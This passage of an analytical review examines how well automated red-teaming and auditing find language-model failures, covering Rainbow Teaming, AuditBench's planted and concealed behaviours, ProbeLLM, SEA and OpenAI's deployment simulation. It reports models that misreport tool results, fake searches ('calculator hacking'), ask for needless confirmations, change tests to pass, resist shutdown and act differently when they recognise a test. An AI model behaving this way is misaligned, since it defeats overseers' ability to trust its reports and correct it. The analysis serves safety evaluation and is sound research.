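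The benefit was much smaller when the goal was to make the target support common misconceptions. With 25 attempts at each of 3,600 false claims, the reverse model alone succeeded on 81.7 percent, the first round on 83.7 percent, and the full mixture on 85.2 percent. Pooling 25 attempts from each of three rounds raised the figure to 93 percent. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that different strategies work for different claims. But pooling also tripled the attempts per claim to 75, which would have produced some of the gain. They don't report a comparison with 75 attempts from the first round alone, which would help show how much.

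Some of these successes are also doubtful evidence that the target failed. In one printed example, the prompt was a first-person account of being bitten by a vampire, and the target continued the story. This counted as support for the claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires. The same Llama model was both the target and the checker of its responses.

### What a full archive leaves out

In the example with six cells, a tester could reach 100 percent coverage and a QD score of 6, the maximum, without producing any questions about the Ethiopian calendar, because the grid has no row for it. If the mutator did write such a question, the sorting program would have to put it in one of the existing cells. It might stay there, because the target would often get it wrong, but coverage would not change, and a better question about Gregorian dates could later replace it.

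The tester could add a row for the Ethiopian calendar. A grid helps most in cases like this, because a generator that can write about that calendar but almost never does would now be told to. Grids also produce more cases than people list by hand. Wang and colleagues listed 25 categories and got 154 combinations, many of which nobody would have written down separately.

However, a mutator that treats the Ethiopian year as having twelve months instead of thirteen can fill the new row with questions about the first twelve. The fault would remain hidden even with every cell full, because coverage shows only that the archive has an entry in each category.

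A full archive can miss failures even within the categories it covers. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse prompts from 12 of their archives, and the success rate of prompts from three other archives fell from 92 to 0.3 percent. When they repeated the search on the retrained model with the same categories, the new prompts succeeded 39 percent of the time.

An outside list of categories makes the result easier to interpret but doesn't remove the problem. Samvelyan and colleagues also gave Rainbow Teaming 100 harmful behaviors from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and had it write ten prompts for each. According to one automatic classifier, the prompts elicited 41 of the behaviors; according to another, only 7. Rainbow Teaming did better on both counts than an earlier method with the same mutator, which elicited 11 and 1. But the result depended heavily on the classifier,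 and the search received the list in advance.

It is harder to test what a search misses when nobody gives it the category. The closest evidence is in the coverage table above. Sampling in proportion to reward, which used no cell labels, missed 20 to 26 percent of the cells that Wang and colleagues had defined, although their own method filled nearly all of them. So a generator may leave out a kind of prompt it can write when nobody names it, even if its training encourages variety. A search that fills a named grid could miss just as much of another grid that nobody has defined, although these numbers can't show how much it would miss.

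An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the material a generator learns from also matters. They usually trained the reverse model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. When they used synthetic conversations instead, the investigator still elicited all 50 harmful behaviors from its own target. But when they put its prompts where a developer's instructions normally go in GPT-4o, success fell from 28 percent to zero. This fits their suspicion that the real conversations contained useful tricks people had invented, though the test was small and measured only how well the prompts carried over to another model.

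### Doing without chosen categories

A program could learn the categories rather than having people choose them. Vassiliades and Mouret note that MAP-Elites can divide the space into irregular regions around a set of points instead of a regular grid, but somebody still has to choose the features that define the space. Wang and colleagues suggest training the descriptors on human feedback, which their method would allow, but they haven't tried it. Learned descriptors would also have the limits of the model that produced them, including any tendency to merge ideas whose differences matter for testing.

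Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, let similar prompts form groups, called species, during the search instead of using a fixed grid. The species determine which prompts the program combines and alters. They tried two measures of similarity, one based on embeddings and one based on a model that judges whether one text implies another, each with two ways of forming groups.

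On the same collection of 3,139 prompts, the four combinations of similarity measure and grouping rule produced 356, 167, 463 and 10 species. Researchers still had to choose the categories without the grid, but now did so indirectly, by choosing the measure and the rule. In the version with 10 species, one species contained 96 percent of the prompts assigned to any species, because chains of small similarities had joined prompts on entirely different subjects.

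They then ran each version ten times, with 2,000 prompts per run. The 50 highest-scoring prompts became less diverse over time in every version, and having more species didn't reliably slow the decline. One version typically ended with only two species but tied for the highest scores. The most promising version combined embeddings with a rule that links close neighbors. Its 21 species in the highest range of scores covered 20 topics.

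However, those topics came from the starting prompts. Every run began with the same 50 prompts from existing datasets, and the analysis labeled later prompts mainly by which of these they descended from or resembled. Counting topics this way can show whether the search kept its original subjects, but it is poorly suited to detecting new ones. The same Llama model also wrote and answered the prompts, which makes shared blind spots more likely. The study is therefore a fair test of whether species preserve variety, which they mostly didn't, but it provides little evidence on whether a search without a grid finds unfamiliar failures.

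Signals from the target are more promising. Li and colleagues' investigator models learn from what the target does, so they can find a prompt that works even if a person wouldn't have expected it to. But people still chose which failures to look for. The false claims came from TruthfulQA, a public set of questions about misconceptions, and another set of behaviors came from a diagnostic manual of mental disorders. The experiments show that the method can find new prompts that produce a known failure, but not that it can find a failure nobody has described, and the reward can't be calculated until somebody specifies the response to look for.

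Testers could measure the limits of any of these methods by hiding a category from the search. They would remove one topic from both the grid and the starting prompts, because the search could otherwise find the topic by altering an example that a person had written. They would then run the search as usual and have people sort the resulting probes using the full list of topics. If the search exposed 30 faults in the hidden topic with its row in the grid and 25 without it, the choice of rows would matter little. If the number fell to 2, a full archive would be poor evidence about anything outside its own categories. Testers could repeat this for each topic and average the results.

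## How much generated probes find when the answer is known

Researchers can measure coverage directly if they know in advance what there is to find. For example, they can plant a behavior in a target model and see whether a generator's probes expose it. When they don't know this, they can compare how much different methods find, or use the pattern of findings to estimate how much is still missing.

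### Planted behaviors

*AuditBench* contains 56 target models, all versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviors, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, becoming much peppier as a conversation goes on, or slightly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

Each behavior appears in four of the targets because the researchers combined two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it. They trained some targets on conversations that demonstrate the behavior and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained every target not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive answers or by using KTO, a tougher method that also penalizes confessions.

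An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each target without knowing what the behavior was. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if another model found the right answer among them. The researchers audited every target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits when its only tool was ordinary conversation. It reliably identified flattery, self-promotion and attempts at emotional bonding, which show up in ordinary replies. It found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a tendency to defer to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. Behaviors that appear only in a particular context were even harder to find. According to the researchers' summary of *AuditBench*, ordinary prompts often failed to elicit the favoritism toward Anthropic or the loyalty to Russia at all.

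The failures were concentrated on particular behaviors, so repeating an audit is a poor way to find the behaviors it usually misses. If every audit had the same 35.5 percent chance of success regardless of the behavior, the chance of all 16 audits of a target failing would be less than one in a thousand.

### More inputs from the same model

The three best tools used a helper model to write 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, run them all on the target and return the results to the agent. Text completion, in which the target continues raw text without the usual chat format, succeeded in 58.0 percent of audits. Having the target write the user's next message succeeded in 53.2 percent, and supplying the first words of the target's reply in 51.6 percent. When the agent wrote the inputs for these tools itself, it succeeded in only about 35 percent of audits, no more often than with conversation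 alone.

The helper was also Claude Haiku 4.5, so it had no concepts that the agent lacked. The model was therefore capable of finding much of what the agent missed. Whether the variety of the inputs explains the difference is less clear, because the helper also supplied far more of them. A comparison with 100 similar inputs would help separate the effect of variety from the effect of number.

The gains depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80 percent of audits when the target had learned the behavior from documents. When the target had learned it from conversations and had the tougher training against confessing, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate across tools was 22.2 percent. A model trained on documents about its own behavior may reproduce parts of them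 when it continues raw text. A failure that arose in some other way might not give the model such obvious text to reproduce.

Anthropic's Petri, which turns short instructions into simulated conversations, uncovered different behaviors. When the agent could read the results of Petri's standard scenarios, it found the tendency to defer to users in 41 audits instead of 17, but the concern for animal welfare in 37 instead of 60. The agent's overall success rate fell to 30.9 percent. Most of those scenarios involve opportunities for sabotage, and few of the planted behaviors resemble sabotage.

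### Evidence that the agent did not use

Sometimes an audit fails because the agent hardly uses a tool that could have revealed the behavior, rather than because the probes missed it. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried that tool.

Other tools distracted the agent. After reading Petri's results, it probed the target about a third as often as usual. In half of these runs, it used its probes to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise. Another tool altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered target often confessed to faults it didn't have. With this tool, the success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

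The agent also misinterpreted good evidence. Petri's summaries of the increasingly peppy model directly described its growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy and guessed wrong. Researchers could measure the probes' coverage separately from the agent's interpretation by giving the transcripts to a judge that knows the planted behavior and counting how often that behavior appears.

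The researchers found one behavior that nobody had planted. They had a model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for anything unexpected, and it flagged targets that finished a reply and then invented the user's next message. This happened in 20.3 percent of the transcripts, almost all from targets with KTO training. A mistake in the training data caused it, and the researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The fault was common and easy to see in transcripts that already existed, so finding it is better evidence for rereading transcripts than for the generator's ability to think of new probes.

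### What planted behaviors leave out

People chose the 14 behaviors, so finding them doesn't show that the agent would find a failure nobody had imagined. Some are also familiar worries in AI safety, so the agent's ten guesses might include one by luck. Researchers could estimate how often lucky matches occur by running the same audits on a model with no planted behavior and checking the agent's guesses against the list.

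There may also be a subtler bias in the agent's favor. For the targets that learned from conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios in which the behavior should appear, and a related model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then looked for it. If the two models tend to generate similar situations, the agent would look where the training had put the behavior. That similarity would make an audit look better than it is, but it could hide a naturally occurring failure.

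Another reason for caution, according to *AuditBench*, is that training a model on one narrow behavior leaves traces that may make the behavior easier to find than a problem that develops gradually during ordinary training.

### Rare examples of a behavior with a name

An audit is easier when the tester can describe the behavior. BLOOM, a tool from Anthropic, starts with a one-sentence description of a behavior, such as encouraging self-harm instead of offering help. A model writes scenarios in which the behavior might occur, plays them out with the target model and scores the conversations. But if the behavior is rare, most of the conversations won't show it.

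Skapars and Manino's BLOOM-WILT makes such examples easier to get. The auditing model revises its opening message and strategy using the scores of earlier attempts. BLOOM-WILT also changes how the target chooses each token, favoring tokens that are likely both normally and when the target is instructed to show the behavior. It excludes tokens that the target would almost never choose normally.

Skapars and Manino tested four small models on eight behaviors. BLOOM-WILT did better than basic BLOOM in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behavior. In tests of whether Qwen3.5-4B would encourage self-harm, the average score for how strongly its replies showed this behavior rose from 51 to 100 percent of the maximum, with the same amount of computing.

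This helps a developer who needs examples to study or to train against. But every method started from the same 100 scenarios for each behavior, so the improvement came from getting more out of those scenarios, not from thinking of new ones. Skapars and Manino acknowledge that a scenario the auditor can't imagine goes untested.

The examples are also weak evidence of what the target tends to do. One of the eight behaviors, included as a harmless control, was bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations, a quirk ChatGPT acquired in training. BLOOM-WILT got a small Llama model to explain the browning of food by comparing it to the social life of a goblin tribe. The quirk came from ChatGPT, not Llama, so the method can apparently produce behavior that the target has no particular tendency to show.

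### Forty times as many errors

When nobody knows what there is to find, researchers can compare two methods by giving them the same budget and counting what each one finds, but the result depends on what they count.

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, describe a search called SEA (stochastic error ascent) that looks for gaps in factual knowledge. It takes its subjects from 28.8 million paragraphs of Wikipedia instead of relying on a model to think of them:

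1. The program picks 40 paragraphs from 13 broad categories.
2. GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions about each paragraph, including rephrased versions, and the target answers them.
3. If the target gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the paragraph counts as a "source error".
4. The program retrieves the paragraphs most similar to the source errors and picks 40 of them at random for the next round.

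If a target failed on a paragraph about the Coptic calendar, the next round might include one about the closely related Ethiopian calendar, even if GPT-4o would never have raised either topic. The program stops following an error if the paragraphs it led to produced few mistakes. The paragraphs also supply the correct answers, which helps keep GPT-4o's own misconceptions out of the answer key. Five students checked 1,000 questions and found that the source paragraph supported the answer every time.

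Song and colleagues report that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, in which a model invents its own tasks. SEA found between 203 and 335 source errors in each of seven targets, while Automated Capability Discovery found between 3 and 13 failed tasks. The 40.7 is the average of the seven ratios, and GPT-4o's ratio of 247 to 3 raises it. In total, SEA found 1,779 errors and Automated Capability Discovery found 56, a ratio of about 32.

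The two counts measure different things because Automated Capability Discovery tries to discard tasks that resemble earlier ones, while SEA looks for paragraphs that resemble earlier failures. SEA's three hundred source errors could therefore come from a few weak subjects, such as the dates of minor sporting events.

Song and colleagues also report that SEA's cost per error was 599 times lower, at $0.006 compared with $3.60, but the two figures again seem to use different units. A 20,000-question search of GPT-4o cost about $41, or 17 cents per source error and about half a cent per wrong answer. The $0.006 therefore appears to be the cost per wrong answer, while the $3.60 is the cost per failed task. If SEA's cost were calculated per source error instead, it would be about 20 times cheaper.

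The SEA paper also compares SEA with AutoBencher, which starts from a topic and repeatedly retrieves related Wikipedia pages to build a difficult benchmark. With equal numbers of questions, the targets got 38 percent of SEA's wrong and 30 percent of AutoBencher's, and the reported improvement of 26.7 percent is the relative increase between those two error rates. SEA's questions were harder for the targets, but they didn't necessarily reveal more kinds of mistake.

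The search takes its subjects from Wikipedia, but twenty rounds of 40 paragraphs test only 800, or about 0.003 percent of Wikipedia's paragraphs. The method is also limited to questions of fact, so it can't find flattery or deception.

### Clusters as kinds of failure

*ProbeLLM* counts kinds of failure instead of individual failures. It starts with questions from existing benchmarks and repeatedly chooses between two ways of writing new ones. In a broad search, the generator sees representative examples of its earlier questions and is asked for a different topic. In a local search, it changes details of an earlier question, such as a name. To choose which question to build on, the program adds each question's failure rate so far to a bonus for rarely used questions. The generator can run code and search the web to check its answers.

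GPT-5.2 then describes what went wrong in each failure. A clustering program groups failures whose questions and descriptions have similar embeddings, and each group counts as one failure mode. A language model summarizes each group using its most typical failures, borderline failures, and similar questions that the target answered correctly.

| Target | Clusters from fixed benchmarks | Clusters from ProbeLLM |
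|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 19 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 18 |

The extra clusters don't simply come from having more failures. For the Llama model, the clusters contained about 240 failures from ProbeLLM and about 240 from the benchmarks. When the researchers clustered equal numbers of failures from both sources together, only a small share of the clusters contained failures from both.

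The ProbeLLM paper concludes that its method uncovers many failure modes that benchmarks miss. That may be true, but the method's local search could produce the same pattern of clusters. This search writes variations on earlier questions, and ten variations on one question can easily form a tight cluster. Benchmark questions vary more, so the failures they expose would tend to form fewer and looser clusters even if the target's underlying faults were the same. Clustering the failures from two separate runs of ProbeLLM would show how much overlap to expect when the method is identical.

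Some of the failures may also come from mistakes in the tests. Human reviewers judged 93.6 percent of the answer keys correct. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an average error rate of about 42 percent. If it was right every time the key was wrong, faulty keys would account for about 15 percent of its recorded failures.

ProbeLLM's results also include a possible sign of a shared blind spot. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and a small Ministral model with different generators and reported the results in separate parts of the paper. The paper doesn't name the generator for one comparison, so the first row of the table below assumes it was GPT-5.2, their usual one.

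| Generator | Clusters found in GPT-5.2 | Clusters found in Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 14 |

GPT-5.2 found more clusters in Ministral than the other generators did, but only half as many in itself. One would expect this if GPT-5.2 overlooked its own weaknesses. The error rates differed less, at 29 percent when GPT-5.2 tested itself and 32 percent when Claude tested it. Each result comes from a single run of a few hundred probes, and small changes in clustering could account for a difference of five clusters. Repeating the experiment several times with the same starting questions would be worthwhile and take few resources.

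### The chance of finding something new

ProbeLLM's clustering program set aside between 32 and 51 percent of failures as noise, depending on the target, because they didn't fit into any group. This makes the clusters easier to interpret, but a tester needs the failures that have appeared only once to estimate how many others remain unseen.

Software engineers have worked on this problem in fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs to find crashes and other errors. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme compares fuzzing to an ecologist's search for species. Each input is like a captured animal, and each kind of program behavior like a species. Böhme describes software as a habitat with many very rare species.

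A method from statistics, the Good–Turing estimate, gives the chance that the next input will reveal a new species:

chance of a new kind ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

where *n* is the number of probes so far and *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If 1,000 probes include 60 such kinds, the chance is about 6 percent. To see why, imagine removing one of the 1,000 probes at random and asking whether its kind would be new to the other 999. The answer would be yes for exactly 60 of them.

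*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that this estimate is useful even when testing has found no errors. An error would be a new kind of behavior, so the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error.

Testers can also estimate how much further testing would help. A common formula from ecology, in simplified form, gives the chance of a new kind after *m* more probes as

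(*f*₁ / *n*) · exp(−2*f*₂*m* / (*f*₁*n*))

where *f*₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If *f*₂ is 30 in the example, another 1,000 probes would lower the chance from 6 percent to about 2.2 percent.

The 6 percent is a probability, not a count of kinds. It could represent 60 unseen kinds that each turn up in one probe in 1,000, or 6,000 that each turn up in one probe in 100,000.

The estimate also assumes the generator works the same way throughout. *STADS* warns that feedback introduces a bias, because one discovery can lead to a surge of others. For example, a generator might write ordinary questions about dates for so long that the estimate falls to 1 percent. Then one question about the Coptic calendar exposes a mistake, the program prompts the generator for more like it, and several new kinds of failure appear within a few probes. Testers could avoid this by switching off the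 feedback and estimating from a fresh batch of independent probes.

The rule for sorting failures into kinds matters just as much. Of the failures ProbeLLM found in Llama 3.1 8B, 37 percent belonged to no cluster. If the tester counts each of these as its own kind, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 37 percent. If the tester discards them, no remaining kind has appeared only once, so the estimate is zero. ProbeLLM's search uses feedback, so neither number is a proper estimate, but the same problem would arise with independent probes.

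Even a perfect sorting rule can't reveal kinds of probes that the generator has no chance of producing. If the generator never writes a probe about the Ethiopian calendar, 1,000 probes will give the same estimate whether the target handles that calendar perfectly or gets every date wrong.

### Estimating the total from two generators

Capture–recapture is the method that ecologists use to estimate a total from the overlap between two searches. Suppose one generator finds 50 kinds of failure, another finds 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The first generator found half of the second one's kinds, so it probably found half of all kinds. The estimated total is

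50 × 40 / 20 = 100

Together the generators found 70 different kinds, so about 30 remain. If there really are 100 kinds, chance alone could easily make the overlap 15 or 25 instead of 20, which would give estimated totals of 133 or 80.

Mordido and Meinel (2020), in *Mark-Evaluate*, apply the method to generated text. They mix generated sentences with real ones, so they know the population size, and score the generated text by the error in the estimate of that size. The score falls when the generated set leaves out whole topics. They state that the method assumes every sample is equally likely to be captured.

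Language models that share habits violate this assumption, because they tend to find the same kinds of failure. This increases the overlap, and since the overlap is the number that the tester divides by, it lowers the estimate. The table shows what happens if there are really 100 kinds and the generators still find 50 and 40 of them:

| Kinds on both lists | Kinds found in total | Estimated total | Estimated to remain | Really remaining |
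|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 28 | 62 | 71 | 9 | 38 |
| 36 | 54 | 56 | 2 | 46 |

The more alike the generators are, the more failures they miss and the more complete the testing appears. The estimate can also be too high. If the generators specialize in different failures and only 10 kinds appear on both lists, the estimate is 200. But models from different companies often have similar habits, so an estimate that is too low seems more likely.

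The kinds that neither generator can propose are an extreme case. Suppose both generators can propose only the same 60 of the 100 kinds, and their findings within those 60 are independent. They would then have about 33 kinds in common, and the estimate would be 60, which is correct for the kinds they can propose but omits the other 40. Adding a thousand more kinds that neither can propose wouldn't change the estimate.

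A tester can still use the estimate as a rough minimum. If two similar generators find 70 kinds and the estimate is 100, there are probably many left to find. An estimate of 71 would be much less informative, because the generators may have searched the same places.

Researchers could measure this bias by planting 100 different failures across a set of targets, having two generators search for them and comparing the estimate with 100. They could repeat this with two generators from the same company, two from different companies, and a generator paired with a group of people to see which combinations give the most accurate estimates. The results would apply only to the kinds of failures somebody thought to plant, and the bias is probably worse for failures nobody thought of.

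## What real conversations show that generated probes miss

Comparing generators can't reveal the failures they all miss. Real users are another source of probes, because they ask about whatever they need. Researchers who have both generated and real questions for the same service can see what the generator omitted.

### What students asked and a generator didn't

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compares generated questions with students' own for a Warsaw University of Technology chatbot that looks up official pages before it answers. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from those pages, and 89 students contributed 322 questions they had recently needed answered.

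Questions about the academic calendar made up 7.5 percent of the students' questions but none of the 1,851 generated ones, even though the generator drew on 165 pages and documents and the students' questions needed only 53. If the generator had written such a question even once in 500 attempts, the chance of finding none would have been less than 3 percent, assuming the questions were independent.

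Gemini can presumably explain what an academic calendar is, so it probably had the concept but didn't use it. Generating more questions would have done little to fix this, because a random sample of 165 generated questions already covered 93 percent of the categories that the full set covered.

The generator also wrote only questions that the pages could answer. No single page answered 49 percent of the students' questions, because the questions were too vague or needed personal details or live information. A good chatbot would decline such questions or ask for clarification, and the generated set never tested whether this one did.

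The search system that did best on the generated questions put the right page among its first five results 90 percent of the time. On the students' questions that had a right page, it did so 53 percent of the time. A program that always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 55 percent. However, the students wrote their questions in a survey, and people may write shorter questions there than they would to a chatbot.

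*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) used real searches from the Danish national encyclopedia to study when it is worth having a language model help with a search. In one method, called HyDE, the model writes an imaginary answer and the program looks for articles that resemble it. On 1,000 real queries, HyDE found at least one document for 86.4 percent, while a less computationally demanding search without this step did so for 72.2 percent, a difference of 14.2 percentage points. On 1,000 generated keyword queries, the difference was 32.9 points. A developer who had only the generated queries would have thought HyDE more than twice as helpful as it was on real ones.

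The size of this illusion depends on the generated queries. For one of Hussain and Nielbo's two other generated sets, their figures imply an advantage of at most about 16 points, close to the advantage on real queries. The cheaper search found nothing for 27.8 percent of real queries and about 38 percent of the generated keyword queries. They also write that generated queries make a language model's help seem necessary for over 90 percent of searches, when only 27.8 percent of real searches need it, but the 90 percent figure doesn't measure the same thing as the 27.8 percent.

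Vocabulary is a better explanation than the length of generated queries, which Hussain and Nielbo partly blame. The keyword queries averaged 6.5 words, close to the real queries' 7.0. But one real user searched for "human anatomy", while a generated query read "impressionism French painting 19th-century style". GPT-5.2 produced the keyword queries by rewriting questions, and it had seen real queries as examples of style, so showing a generator what users write may not be enough to make it write like them.

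The two studies had conflicting results on keyword search. Adding it to a search by meaning helped with real queries in Denmark, but in Warsaw it helped only with generated ones. The studies also measured success differently, since the Danish one counted any document and the Polish one only the right page. Still, a tester can't correct for the errors in generated queries by assuming they always go in the same direction.

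### Replaying old conversations

Both of those studies tested search software. OpenAI has used real conversations to test the language model itself. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

1. Pick random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
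2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has described yet.
4. Have a grading model count how often each known kind of misbehavior occurs. These rates are the predictions for the new model.
5. After the release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

Tests drawn from real conversations don't need a probe generator. If someone once asked the old model to convert an Ethiopian date, the new model may get the same question, even if no language model would have thought of it.

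Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding tool and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, of which eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine involve the model's conduct, such as claiming to work in the background when it can't.

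The researchers measure a prediction's error by dividing the larger of the predicted and actual rates by the smaller. A perfect prediction has an error of 1, and a prediction of 10 cases per 100,000 replies when 15 occur has an error of 1.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error of 1.5. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

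| Misbehavior | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Predicted rate, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts it believes are false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools' results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its largest error was a factor of 21, on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation software and the real ChatGPT, because replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 should have reproduced its actual rates but didn't. They estimate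 that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The simulation's median error of 1.5 is about the same as the published rates give for simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. On the statistical test the researchers chose in advance, the simulation did no better overall than this assumption. It did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most want to know about these kinds, but nobody can identify them until after the release.

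Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's conventional tests, which covers only harmful content. Across three releases, a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them and the conventional test in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the conventional test 9 times.

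The conventional test in this comparison also consists of real conversations, which OpenAI chose because earlier models had misbehaved in them, so the comparison doesn't measure what generated probes miss. The results suggest that random conversations predict how rates will change better than difficult ones do, but they don't show how well model-written probes would have predicted those changes.

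OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered, but the researchers registered only the first set before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions about six weeks later, when GPT-5.4 was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the results. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing the simulation with. They disclose all of this and say that the final comparison with the conventional test doesn't count as confirmation.

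### A new failure in ordinary requests

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5 conversations with the newer model and found that their automated audit of the replies "would have surfaced" the behavior before release. Users' ordinary requests brought it out without anyone having to write a probe about browsers or calculators.

The researchers ran this audit after they knew about the failure. It was also an easy case, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior they measured. They describe the result as limited evidence that the audit is sensitive enough.

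It also doesn't show that generated probes would have missed the failure. A generator that writes many everyday questions involving arithmetic might well have triggered it. To find out, researchers could have a generator write as many probes for GPT-5.1 as there were replayed conversations, then run the same audit on both sets of replies. The paper reports no such comparison.

For GPT-5.4, the team audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehavior. They conclude that no such kind occurs in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. This assumes that the audit catches every new kind that appears at least ten times, but a judge with a blind spot would miss some of them.

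### Old conversations that anyone can use

Outsiders can't read private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to share their conversations in exchange for free access to older OpenAI models. When they replayed 100,000 of these conversations, the average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones.

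*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this test to more models. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on the WildChat conversations at a rate similar to its rate in real use, although people had written those messages at least a year before the model existed. Familiar kinds of questions can therefore sometimes reveal new failures.

WildChat did worst on the six kinds of misbehavior most relevant to agents, such as misreporting completed work. The errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest, probably because WildChat contains little agentic work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent were only a greeting.

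Sheahan and Carroll also found some evidence in favor of generated scenarios. They had 15 models from four companies respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether anything was wrong with each reply. Eleven of the models also had scores from Anthropic's Petri, and 53 of the 55 pairs of these models came in the same order on both. Generated scenarios may therefore be good enough for ranking models.

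But two tests can agree that one model misbehaves more than another while finding different misbehavior. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common faults, such as invented facts, may largely determine Petri's overall scores, even though its scenarios target rarer and more serious ones. Comparing the failures by kind would be more informative than comparing rankings.

### When the target suspects a test

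A target may behave better when it recognizes a test, so artificial probes can miss a failure even when they cover the right subject. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge which conversations came from tests. It classified as tests 5.4 percent of the real conversations, 5.1 percent of the simulated ones, and 98.9 to 100 percent of those from conventional tests.

In 0.018 percent of real conversations and 0.007 percent of simulated ones, GPT-5.2 reasoned while replying that somebody was testing its alignment. It did so in 26.8 percent of conversations from tests of whether it would scheme against its developers.

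Simulated conversations have an advantage here because everything before the last reply comes from a real conversation. Many of the conventional tests were also easy to spot. They included math contests and programming exercises, and the detector relied largely on clues such as exam-style questions. A casual question written by a probe generator might be much harder to tell from a real one.

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder, because the agent's actions depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the results of the agent's actions. They showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time. That rate rose to 49.5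 percent, about what guessing would give, when the simulating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only versions of online services.

This puts a generator back into the test, although it only fills in the surroundings and doesn't choose the task. If it never produces a certain kind of error message, for example, the test won't show how the agent reacts to one.

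In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, written for Anthropic's fellowship program, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave similar help to Petri's auditor, which normally has to invent a whole software project. They let it use real system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model), tool definitions and code. In each of five scenarios, the target has to fix a program so that it passes a test that no correct program could pass, and the audit checks whether the target changes the test even though the user has forbidden it.

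To measure realism, a judge compared one audit with one real coding session and picked the one that seemed real. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picked the audit, so 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell the two apart. Over 50 audits, the real materials raised this rate from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The judge also described the audits as "too clean" much less often.

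Claude Sonnet 4.5, the target in these audits, didn't cheat significantly more or less often in the realistic versions. Perhaps the artificial versions hadn't affected its behavior much, or even the improved audits were too easy to recognize. The researchers call this result preliminary and suggest that a target might change its behavior only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it.

The materials helped less when the scenario was implausible. In one such scenario, the target learns that a newer model will replace it and has a chance to prevent its own shutdown. With the real materials, the win rate against a mixed set of real conversations stayed near zero. Making the scenario more detailed and realistic raised the win rate to 15.0 percent, and adding the materials raised it to 19.3 percent. In tests for flattery, giving the auditor real user messages as inspiration didn't help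 much either.

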